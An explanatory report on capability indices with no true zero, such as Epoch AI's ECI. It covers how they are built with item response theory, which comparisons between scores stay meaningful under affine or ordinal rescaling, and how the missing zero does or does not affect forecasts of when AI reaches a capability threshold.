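# Forecasting when AI will reach a capability level from indices that have no true zero

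## What is a capability index without a true zero, and how is one built?

A capability index is a single number that summarises how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs across many tests. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Because the index covers models released over several years, forecasters can extrapolate from past growth in scores to estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability.

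However, the numbers have no true zero. A true zero is a point at which none of the measured quantity is present, as with a length of zero metres. A score of 0 on the ECI does not mean that a model has no capability. GPT-5's score of 150 shows only how it compares with other models, not how much capability it has. This follows from how researchers build the index.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

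A capability index is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. A benchmark separates models only over a limited range of ability. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0%, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives an example of each. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The later o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense in reading.

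A benchmark's floor and ceiling are not always 0% and 100%. Random guessing on questions with four options earns 25%, and errors in the answer key can prevent a model from reaching 100%.

A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says this tends to happen within one to three years. The frontier is the highest score any model has reached by a given date. On a single benchmark, it rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then flattens near the ceiling, even if the models improve at a constant pace. A forecaster who needs several years of data therefore has to combine benchmarks of different difficulty.

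### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How the resulting numbers can be used depends on the type of scale they form. The standard classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by the changes one can make to all the numbers at once without losing the information they carry.

An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number, but the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 4 and 5. Any monotone transformation gives an equally good ordinal scale, because it keeps the order even if it stretches or shrinks the gaps unevenly.

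On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, the relative size of gaps is meaningful too. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is an affine transformation, which multiplies every value by one positive constant and adds another constant. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10 in Celsius, and 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale.

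A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only change it allows is a change of unit, such as from inches to feet. Length, weight and temperature measured from absolute zero are all ratio scales. Stevens classed calendar dates as an interval scale, because different calendars use different year zeros, but periods of time as a ratio scale, so ten years is twice five years.

Velleman and Wilkinson criticize this classification in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, particularly its use as a guide in designing statistical software. More usefully for this report, Narens (1981) warns that anyone who assigns a variable to one of these types is already making empirical assumptions about it. Drawing an index with evenly spaced tick marks does not make it an interval scale.

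### The equation behind the index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe each AI model by one number and each benchmark by two. Their equation for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%. The curve flattens out near 100% when capability far exceeds difficulty and near 0% when difficulty far exceeds capability, so the equation has the floor and the ceiling built in. Statisticians call an assumed curve like this a link function, and whether this one has the right shape is disputed.

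The third quantity, α, is the benchmark slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its difficulty. It depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Climbing from 20% to 80% on any benchmark requires α(C − D) to rise by 2.77, so a model must gain 2.77/α points, which is about 35 on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

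The form of the equation comes from item response theory, which psychometricians developed to compare people who sat different tests. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe two versions. In the Rasch model, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a slope for each question, called its discrimination. Ho and colleagues use the two-parameter form but apply it to whole benchmarks, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They acknowledge the drawback that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both roughly doubles its weight in the index, even though the answers are the same.

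### How overlapping results connect the models

Ho and colleagues took their data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, which combines Epoch's own evaluations with scores from outside sources. They dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four fifths are missing, and many pairs of models have few or no benchmarks in common.

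An invented example shows how the equation handles missing scores. Suppose that every slope equals 1, and call three models Old, Bridge and New. Old scores 27% on benchmark A. Bridge scores 88% on A and 27% on a harder benchmark B. New scores 73% on B and was never tested on A. On the S-curve, a score of 27% means that a model's capability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 73% means 1 unit above, and 88% means 2 units above. So Old is 1 unit below A, and Bridge is 2 units above A. Since Bridge is also 1 unit below B, B must be 3 units harder than A. New is 1 unit above B, so it is 4 units above A and 5 units above Old.

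The example gives a distance between Old and New even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. Neither benchmark could have measured that distance alone, because on the same assumptions New would score 98% on A and Old would score 2% on B. The comparison depends entirely on Bridge, so if Bridge scored unusually high on A by chance, that error would directly affect the estimated gap between Old and New. This is one reason to connect the benchmarks through many models.

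In the real data the slopes are also unknown, and the scores never agree perfectly. The 255 unknowns are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to keep the search stable. They used no information about release dates or computing power. The estimated capabilities of frontier models rise roughly in a straight line over time, and this trend is a finding at least in the sense that the equation does not include time.

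The fit is decent but not tight. Ho and colleagues measure it with R², which equals 1 when predictions match the actual scores perfectly. R² averages 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the misses follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, and Google's Gemini models do better there. One number per model cannot capture these differences. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single-number assumption is false, but defend it as the simplest thing to try first.

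### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

In the example with Old, Bridge and New, the scores fixed every distance but left one thing open: the difficulty of A itself. It could be 0, or 7, or −300, and the other numbers would move along with it. The same holds for the full equation, because capability and difficulty enter only through their difference. Add any constant δ to every C and every D, and

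α((C + δ) − (D + δ)) = α(C − D).

The unit is open too. Divide every C and every D by a positive number k, multiply every slope by k, and

kα(C/k − D/k) = α(C − D).

In both cases every predicted score stays the same, so no benchmark result, however precise, could favour one version over another. (A negative k would also satisfy the equation, but it would reverse the ranking of the models, and requiring positive slopes excludes it.) The table gives an example.

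| Version | α | C | D | α(C − D) | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Add 100 to C and D | 2 | 103 | 102 | 2 | 88% |
| Multiply C and D by 10, divide α by 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 88% |

Together, the two changes are an affine transformation, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the equation is right, the index is therefore an interval scale, and its zero and unit are set by convention.

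Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting raw scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60. A model at zero would score 50% on WinoGrande, so it would still have some capability.

The ECI uses a different convention. Epoch AI picks two anchor models, whose scores it fixes in advance, and stretches the scale to fit them:

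ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

With the raw scores just given, a gap of 0.84 raw units becomes 20 ECI points, so one raw unit is worth about 24 points. GPT-4 would score 125. The raw scale's zero would fall near 87 on the ECI, and the ECI's zero would fall at about −3.7 on the raw scale. The two zeros are in different places, and neither marks an absence of capability. These conversions are only an illustration, because the published ECI rests on a later fit to more data and uses a slightly different anchor. The anchor is GPT-5 at its medium setting in replies to the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, while the paper lists GPT-5 at its high setting. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves", describes the scale as arbitrary and says it may revisit the calibration points.

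### How Epoch AI fits the current ECI

The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch. Epoch AI's *Overview* gave 41 in June 2026, and by September Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with published scores for 264 models. The benchmarks range from old tests such as WinoGrande to recent ones such as Humanity's Last Exam. Since launch, the index has also added the time horizons of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

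To make benchmarks comparable, Epoch AI rescales their scores before the fit so that random guessing counts as zero. On questions with four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, because the model scored 15 of the 75 possible percentage points above chance. Where Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it also rescales scores so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a raw score of 30% there becomes about 53%. If a model has results at several settings, for example with more or less time to reason, Epoch AI uses the highest for each benchmark, so the index describes what a model can do at its best. Epoch AI excludes models from before 2023 because data on them are sparse.

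To enter the index, a model currently needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after this rescaling, although Epoch AI's list of benchmarks states a looser rule of four scores of any kind. The stricter rule is used because the S-curve flattens at its ends, so a score of 99% shows that a model is well above a benchmark's difficulty but gives little idea how far above. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

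Epoch AI originally fitted the ECI by least squares, as in the paper, and still uses a version of that method for its separate scores for particular fields, as *Domain-specific ECI* describes. By late 2026 it used a Bayesian method for the main index. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of values that the analyst considers possible for each unknown, weighs every combination by how well it accounts for the observed scores, and produces a probability distribution instead of a single best answer. For capability and difficulty, Epoch AI starts by treating all values between −50 and 50 on its own raw scale as equally likely, a range wide enough that the data determine the result.

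The weighing requires an assumption about how actual scores scatter around the expected score. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1, which suits percentages. Since the distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, scores at the very ends move to 0.001 or 0.999. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the scatter is

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the noise level of the particular benchmark. At an expected score of 50% the scatter equals s; at 90% it shrinks to 0.6 times s, and at 99% to about 0.2 times s. Each benchmark has its own s, estimated along with everything else, so an erratic benchmark pulls less on the result than a consistent one. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works with a simpler kind of noise and arrives at a helpful way to think about this: the post treats slope, difficulty and noise as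 the three properties that determine how precisely one benchmark score pins down a model's ECI.

The zero and unit are arbitrary here too, so Epoch AI has to fix them by convention to run the calculation. It requires the difficulties of all benchmarks to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. The computer then draws thousands of sets of values, each plausible given the whole table of scores. Epoch AI converts each set separately to the usual scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the temporary convention does not affect the published numbers.

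A model's published ECI is its average score across these sets. It comes with a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Given the statistical model and its assumptions, the score has a 90% probability of lying in that range. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are 130 and 150 in every set, and this affects the error margin of any forecast. Epoch AI repeats the calculation as new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

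### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

The other common family of ratings does without benchmarks and relies on contests. Arpad Elo developed the best-known system for chess. If player i has rating R(i) and player j has rating R(j), the expected result for player i is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. After each game both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected result, so a surprise win earns more than a predictable one. For AI models, Truong and Koyejo describe the use of such ratings in Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models and pick the one they prefer. Each preference counts as a win.

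The Elo formula also uses only differences between ratings. Ratings of 1,200 and 1,000 give the same prediction as 200 and 0, so an Elo rating has no true zero either. Its unit is also a convention, but it is easier to interpret than the ECI's because a 400-point gap always means odds of ten to one, whichever two contestants meet. The same gap in ECI points changes the expected score by different amounts on different benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own slope. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out leaderboards that publish Elo-style ratings.

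Behind Elo's system stands a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each contestant a positive number, its strength, and sets the chance that i beats j at

strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a contestant of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 75% of contests, or at odds of three to one. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same odds, so the unit is arbitrary. Adding a constant to both strengths does change the odds. Adding 10, for example, gives strengths of 13 and 11, a nearly even match. Bradley–Terry strength is therefore a ratio scale with a true zero. An Elo rating is the base-10 logarithm of this strength, multiplied by 400 and shifted by a constant. Each halving of strength lowers the rating by about 120 points, and the rating falls without limit as strength approaches zero, so no Elo rating corresponds to zero strength.

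However, a Bradley–Terry strength of zero means only that a contestant would lose every contest against any opponent of positive strength. A language model whose answers nobody ever prefers may still write correct sentences. Similarly, a model with twice the strength of another has twice the odds of beating any given opponent, but it is not necessarily twice as capable.

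## Which comparisons between index scores are meaningful?

When an index has no true zero, only some comparisons between its scores are meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical claim meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change that the type of scale permits. The permitted changes are the affine transformations for an interval scale and all monotone transformations for an ordinal scale.

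A claim about index scores is meaningful here if no permitted change to the index alters whether the claim is true. One counterexample is enough to show that a claim is not meaningful. A meaningful claim can still be wrong. For example, the claim that GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-5 is meaningful because it is false on every version of the index.

The test assumes the type of scale is known. If the equation behind the ECI is right, the index is an interval scale, and the calculations below assume this. Whether equal gaps in the index represent equal gaps in capability is a separate question.

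### The same four models on two scales

The raw scores from Ho and colleagues make it possible to try the test on real numbers. With these scores filled in, the earlier formula for the ECI becomes

ECI = 130 + (C − 1.81) × 20/0.84

The last column of the table gives the values that Epoch AI has published.

| Model | Raw score | Converted to ECI | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.8 |
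| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150.0 | 150.0 |

The converted scores for GPT-4 and o3 differ from the published ones by less than a point. One reason for the difference is that the published index comes from a later fit. A still later edition from Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the shifts between fits are small compared with the uncertainty in the score.

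Model settings also complicate comparisons between Ho and colleagues' scores and those in the published table. Ho and colleagues score o3 at its high setting, while the table lists o3 at 147.1 for both its medium and high settings.

When Epoch AI refits the index, it changes its estimates of how far apart the models are. Unlike a change of scale, a refit can't be reversed by multiplying every score by one constant and adding another. A comparison that passes the invariance test can therefore still change after a refit.

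### Applying the test

If an affine transformation turns every score x into ax + b, subtracting one score from another removes b, and dividing one gap by another also removes a. These two facts are enough to tell which common types of claim are meaningful. The table uses the converted scores. Its last two rows use a level of 3.70 on the raw scale, or 175 on the ECI, which is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4.

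| Comparison | Raw scale | ECI | Same on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is GPT-5 above o3? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 1.05 | 25 | No |
| o3's position on the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 87% | 87% | Yes |
| GPT-5's score divided by GPT-4's | 1.66 | 1.20 | No |
| GPT-5's score as a share of the higher level | 72% | 86% | No |
| GPT-5's position on the way from GPT-4 to the higher level | 50% | 50% | Yes |

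Ratios of scores are not meaningful because they depend on where the zero lies. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the raw scale and 1.20 times on the ECI (1.19 with GPT-4's published score of 125.8). If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every ECI score, GPT-5 would have exactly twice GPT-4's score, 50 against 25. Moving the zero up towards GPT-4's score can make the ratio arbitrarily large, and moving it far down brings the ratio close to 1. So a headline that used these scores to call one model "20% more capable" than another would be meaningless.

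"Percent of the way" claims are meaningful only if they name a starting point. On both scales, o3 is 87% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because this figure is a ratio of two gaps. Saying that GPT-5 is 86% of the way to a score of 175 assumes a starting point of zero, and on the raw scale the figure is 72%. If the starting point is GPT-4, GPT-5 is halfway there on either scale.

This repair works more generally. Dzhafarov's *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* points out that any unambiguous claim that fails the test can be made to pass by stating the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "GPT-5 is 25 points above GPT-4" fails because the gap is 1.05 on the raw scale. An ECI point is one twentieth of the gap between the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the claim can be rewritten as "the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5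 is 1.25 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5", which is true on both scales.

Even a single ECI score can be read this way, because it is a comparison between a model and the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4's converted score of 125 means that GPT-4 is below Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, a model's error margin also describes its position relative to the anchors.

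Ho and colleagues similarly suggest reading their raw scale in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". On their estimates, o1-mini at its high setting is about half a jump above GPT-4. They also extrapolate the frontier to about 4.4 raw units by October 2028, a score that means little by itself but is about 1.7 jumps above GPT-5. They acknowledge that nobody has a clear idea which tasks a system two jumps above today's best could perform.

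Predicted benchmark scores are also meaningful, since changing the index's zero or unit doesn't affect them. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and offers a chart that converts it into expected scores on individual benchmarks.

### Rates of progress

A rate of progress is a gap divided by a period of time. As with gaps, the size of a rate depends on the unit of the index, but the ratio of two rates does not.

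Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier, placing the break where the fit was best, in April 2024. Progress was 0.352 raw units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year. The later rate is almost twice the earlier one on either scale (Ho and colleagues give the ratio as 1.95).

Such a ratio has no unit, so it can be compared with results from other indices. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration of the ECI, also in April 2024. The two analyses agree closely, although one uses raw units and the other ECI points. However, they share much of their data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI reports a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

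Epoch AI likewise says that "absolute slope values are meaningless", while a change in the slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. It also says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, which amounts to saying that the ECI is an interval scale. This second claim needs more support than the first. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

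### Why a forecast does not need a true zero

A forecast of when the frontier will reach a certain score also turns out to be a comparison of gaps. Suppose that the frontier rises in a straight line. At time t0 its score is S, and it gains r points a year. Its score at a later time t is then

S + r(t − t0)

Let T be the threshold score, meaning the score that corresponds to the capability level in question. Setting the expression above equal to T and solving for t gives the crossing date:

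crossing date = t0 + (T − S)/r

Now change the scale by replacing every score x with ax + b. The current score becomes aS + b and the threshold becomes aT + b. The rate becomes ar, because a constant added to every score does not affect how fast the scores rise. The waiting time on the new scale is

[(aT + b) − (aS + b)] / (ar) = a(T − S) / (ar) = (T − S)/r

Both a and b cancel, so the crossing date is the same on every version of an interval scale.

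Heating water is an everyday parallel. Water at 20 degrees Celsius that warms by 10 degrees a minute reaches 100 degrees after 8 minutes. In Fahrenheit, it starts at 68 degrees, warms by 18 degrees a minute and reaches 212 degrees, again after 8 minutes. Neither calculation requires knowing where absolute zero is.

In an AI example, the threshold could be as far above GPT-5's score as that score is above GPT-4's. The calculation starts from GPT-5's score on its release date, 7 August 2025, and uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 raw units a year.

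| | Raw scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's score | 2.65 | 150 |
| Threshold score | 2.65 + 1.05 = 3.70 | 150 + 25 = 175 |
| Rate per year | 0.55 | 0.55 × 20/0.84 = 13.1 |
| Waiting time | 1.05/0.55 = 1.91 years | 25/13.1 = 1.91 years |
| Crossing date | July 2027 | July 2027 |

An index can therefore support a forecast without a true zero. However, the date in the table is only as reliable as the assumed rate, and the threshold is not yet linked to what a model at that level could do. The rate and that link both have to come from outside the scale.

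The cancellation works only if the forecaster converts the threshold along with the scores. If a forecast gives its threshold only as "175" and Epoch AI later chooses different calibration points, the same number would mark a different level of capability. A threshold defined by named models, such as "one more GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gap", would still mark the same level.

A threshold defined by a gap between scores can shift when the index is refit. With GPT-4 at the published 125.8, the gap is 24.2 points and the threshold falls to 174.2. If the rate stayed at 13.1 points a year, the crossing date would come about three weeks earlier. With GPT-4 at 126.2, as in the later edition, it would come about a month earlier. The effect is minor in this example, but it grows with the number of gaps a forecaster adds together.

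### Where the missing zero does change the date

The zero matters again if a forecaster assumes that scores grow by a constant percentage each year, as people often do with prices or populations. Percentage growth is calculated from the ratio of two scores, so it depends on where the zero is set.

Suppose a forecaster fits such a curve through GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5. On the raw scale, scores grow by 23% a year and the curve reaches the threshold of 3.70 in March 2027. On the ECI, scores grow by 8% a year and the curve reaches the same threshold, 175, in August 2027, five months later. A straight line through the two models reaches the threshold at the start of January 2028 on both scales, because the gap from GPT-5 to the threshold is the same size as the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and so takes as long to cover.

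"Constant percentage growth in the index" is not a well-defined assumption on an interval scale, but this does not mean that progress follows a straight line. An accelerating trend can still be well defined. For example, a forecaster may assume that the yearly gain rises by 10% each year, because that percentage compares one gap between scores with another.

### What order alone allows

If the gaps between scores carry no information, the index is only an ordinal scale, and far fewer claims are meaningful. Even comparisons of averages are not. On the raw scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 average 2.13, slightly below the 2.16 average of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. Cubing every raw score keeps the four models in the same order but changes the averages to 11.4 and 10.9, which puts the first pair ahead. This reversal cannot happen on an interval scale, because an affine transformation changes both averages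 in the same way.

The order of the scores is still enough to date past events. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release, and that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures depend only on the release dates and the ranking, so any transformation of the scores that preserves their order would leave them unchanged.

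The lag between two groups of developers can be measured in the same way. For each model from the trailing group, the lag is how much earlier the leading group first reached the same score. Lags are periods of time, so their averages and ratios are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stating the gap in months is therefore safer than stating it in ECI points, and most readers will find it easier to understand.

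However, even a ranking can be uncertain. In the later edition of the index, Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 and GPT-4 scores 126.2, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. If GPT-4 was slightly ahead, its lead continued until at least April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo appeared with a score of 127.6. The date when GPT-4 was overtaken would then be about six weeks later.

The order of scores is also enough to determine when a model passed a fixed marker, such as the difficulty of a benchmark. If no model has passed the marker yet, order shows only that the crossing date lies in the future. Order alone can't be used to extrapolate that date, because rescaling the index can change the date while preserving the order. For example, doubling all distances above GPT-5's score of 2.65 on the raw scale preserves the order of all possible scores and leaves the trend up to GPT-5 unchanged, but it moves the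 threshold from 3.70 to 4.75. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would then reach the threshold 3.8 years after GPT-5's release, in June 2029 instead of July 2027.

Stretching the upper part of the scale could delay the forecast date by any amount, and compressing it could bring the date close to the present. An ordinal index is compatible with all of these dates. A forecaster who gives a particular date is relying on the size of the gaps between scores, including gaps above any score a model has reached so far.

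### A price index built on an arbitrary scale

Economists use capability scores in a calculation where the missing zero is equally harmless. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures how fast the price of AI services has fallen for a given level of capability. Following the price of each existing model misses most of the decline, because developers tend to leave old prices alone and release better models at similar prices. Zhu therefore estimates a capability score θ for 782 models from benchmark results and fits the equation

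log price = α + βθ + δ(month)

β describes how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. δ(month) shows how the price of constant capability changes from month to month, and this is the quantity of interest.

The scale of θ has no natural zero or unit. Zhu fixes it by giving GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Suppose that someone else prefers the scale aθ + b. Replacing β with β/a gives

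(β/a)(aθ + b) = βθ + βb/a

The extra term βb/a is the same for every model in every month, so the constant α absorbs it and δ does not change. Zhu's main estimate is that the price of constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A different zero and unit would give the same figures. Zhu adds that the change of scale must stay constant over time. If the unit drifted from month to month, the drift would show up as a change in price.

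The spacing of the models appears less robust than their ranking. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, because their results are consistent with test questions having leaked into the training data. Removing these six hardly changes the ranking (the rank correlation is 0.998, where 1 means an identical order). But if Zhu treats the capability scores as exact, removing them reduces the estimated annual price decline from 59% to 32%. The main estimate, which allows for error in the scores, changes less, from 40% to 29%, and this smaller shift could be due to chance.

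## Are equal gaps in the index equal gaps in capability?

The equation behind the ECI uses an assumed curve to convert benchmark scores into gaps in the index, and a different curve would give different gaps for the same scores. The equation therefore does not establish Epoch AI's claim that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Gregory Lewis raises this objection in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay he wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought. He argues that inferring capability from a test result takes two steps. The result has to reflect what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as mathematical ability. Even if each step is only a loose correlation, a higher result usually indicates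 greater capability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4 out of 10, but it doesn't follow that the first pupil is 50% better. The size of a gap in results reflects the size of the gap in capability only if both steps are close to exact laws, as they are when a stopwatch measures how fast someone runs 100 metres.

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test. Designers of classical IQ tests rank people by their total scores and then spread the ranks along a bell curve with an average of 100. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the designers chose that curve, not because they measured equal differences in intelligence. In Lewis's view, the choice of a logistic curve makes gaps in the ECI equal in the same way.

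The index's gaps have conflicted at least once with people's impressions. Many people were more impressed by the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues estimated that the later jump was perhaps twice as large. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the oldest models' scores unreliable. Lewis thinks the gaps follow from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match impressions. Impressions are too vague to settle the question, but they do not support the claim that equal gaps are equally impressive either.

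### How the curve creates the gaps

Solving the index equation for the distance between a model and a benchmark gives

C − D = (1/α) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the model's score as a fraction. With a slope of 1, a score of 27% becomes −1, a score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 88% becomes 2. The rise from 50% to 88% therefore counts for twice as much capability as the rise from 27% to 50%, although it is only about 1.6 times as large in percentage points.

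Other curves give other gaps. The table compares the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which is the S-curve that belongs to the bell curve, and with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. In each column, the unit is the rise from 27% to 50%. (The percentages are rounded.)

| Rise in score | Logistic | Cumulative normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
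| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 88% to 98% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The curves roughly agree in the middle and disagree near the ends. On the logistic curve, the last ten points before the ceiling represent as much capability as the 38 points before them, while on the straight line they represent about a quarter as much. So the choice of curve matters most for benchmarks that are nearly saturated or that almost no model can do yet.

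Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard for it. They used an S-curve to smooth the two corners where the line flattens. They also note that benchmark scores tend to follow S-curves over time and as developers use more computing power. But this supports an S-curve between accuracy and capability only if capability rises evenly with time or with the scale of computing power, which is part of what a forecaster is trying to find out.

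They also fitted the index with the straight line in place of the logistic curve. R² was 0.868 with the line and 0.864 with the logistic curve. The Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit, was slightly better for the logistic curve. When they held back some of the scores and tried to predict them (cross-validation), both did about equally well. The benchmark results collected so far aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

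With enough data, such a question can be answered. Lewis gives the example of chess, where ratings originally relied on the normal curve. Weaker players beat stronger ones more often than that curve predicted, so it was replaced by the logistic curve, which allows for more upsets. But chess has a huge number of recorded games, while AI benchmarks have few scores near the ends of the curve, and those scores are noisy.

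### Why all benchmarks need the same shape

Putting all models on one scale also requires assuming that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position (the difficulty) and stretch (the slope). If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on an easy benchmark with a slope of 1, the distance from the second model to the third is twice the distance from the first to the second. On a harder benchmark with a slope of 0.5, the same models score 27%, 38% and 62%. The equation converts these scores to the same two distances, so one scale fits both benchmarks.

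Now suppose each benchmark can have its own curve, as long as more capable models score higher. Someone could then claim that the distance between the second and third models is five times as large as before, without changing any predicted score. The easy benchmark's curve would need to climb very slowly between 50% and 88%, and the harder benchmark's curve between 38% and 62%.

This works for any order-preserving change. Let g be a benchmark's curve, so that a model's expected score is g(C). Replace every capability C with f(C), where f is any increasing function, and replace the curve g with a new one that first undoes f. The expected score is

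g(f⁻¹(f(C))) = g(C)

The same adjustment works for all benchmarks at once, so no result could support one version of the index over another. The results determine only the order of the models, which makes the index an ordinal scale.

Psychometricians use models of this kind deliberately. The best known is Mokken scaling, from 1971, which assumes that the chance of answering each question correctly never falls as ability rises, but does not specify the shape of the curves. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) lists it among several theories of capability that an evaluator could adopt. Jo and Wilson argue that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only under some such theory, and that AI evaluators seldom state theirs. For example, if capability means average accuracy, two models with the same accuracy are equally capable. Under item response theory, one can be rated more capable if they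 fail different questions and those questions have different slopes. Jo and Wilson do not think any of these theories is strictly better than the others.

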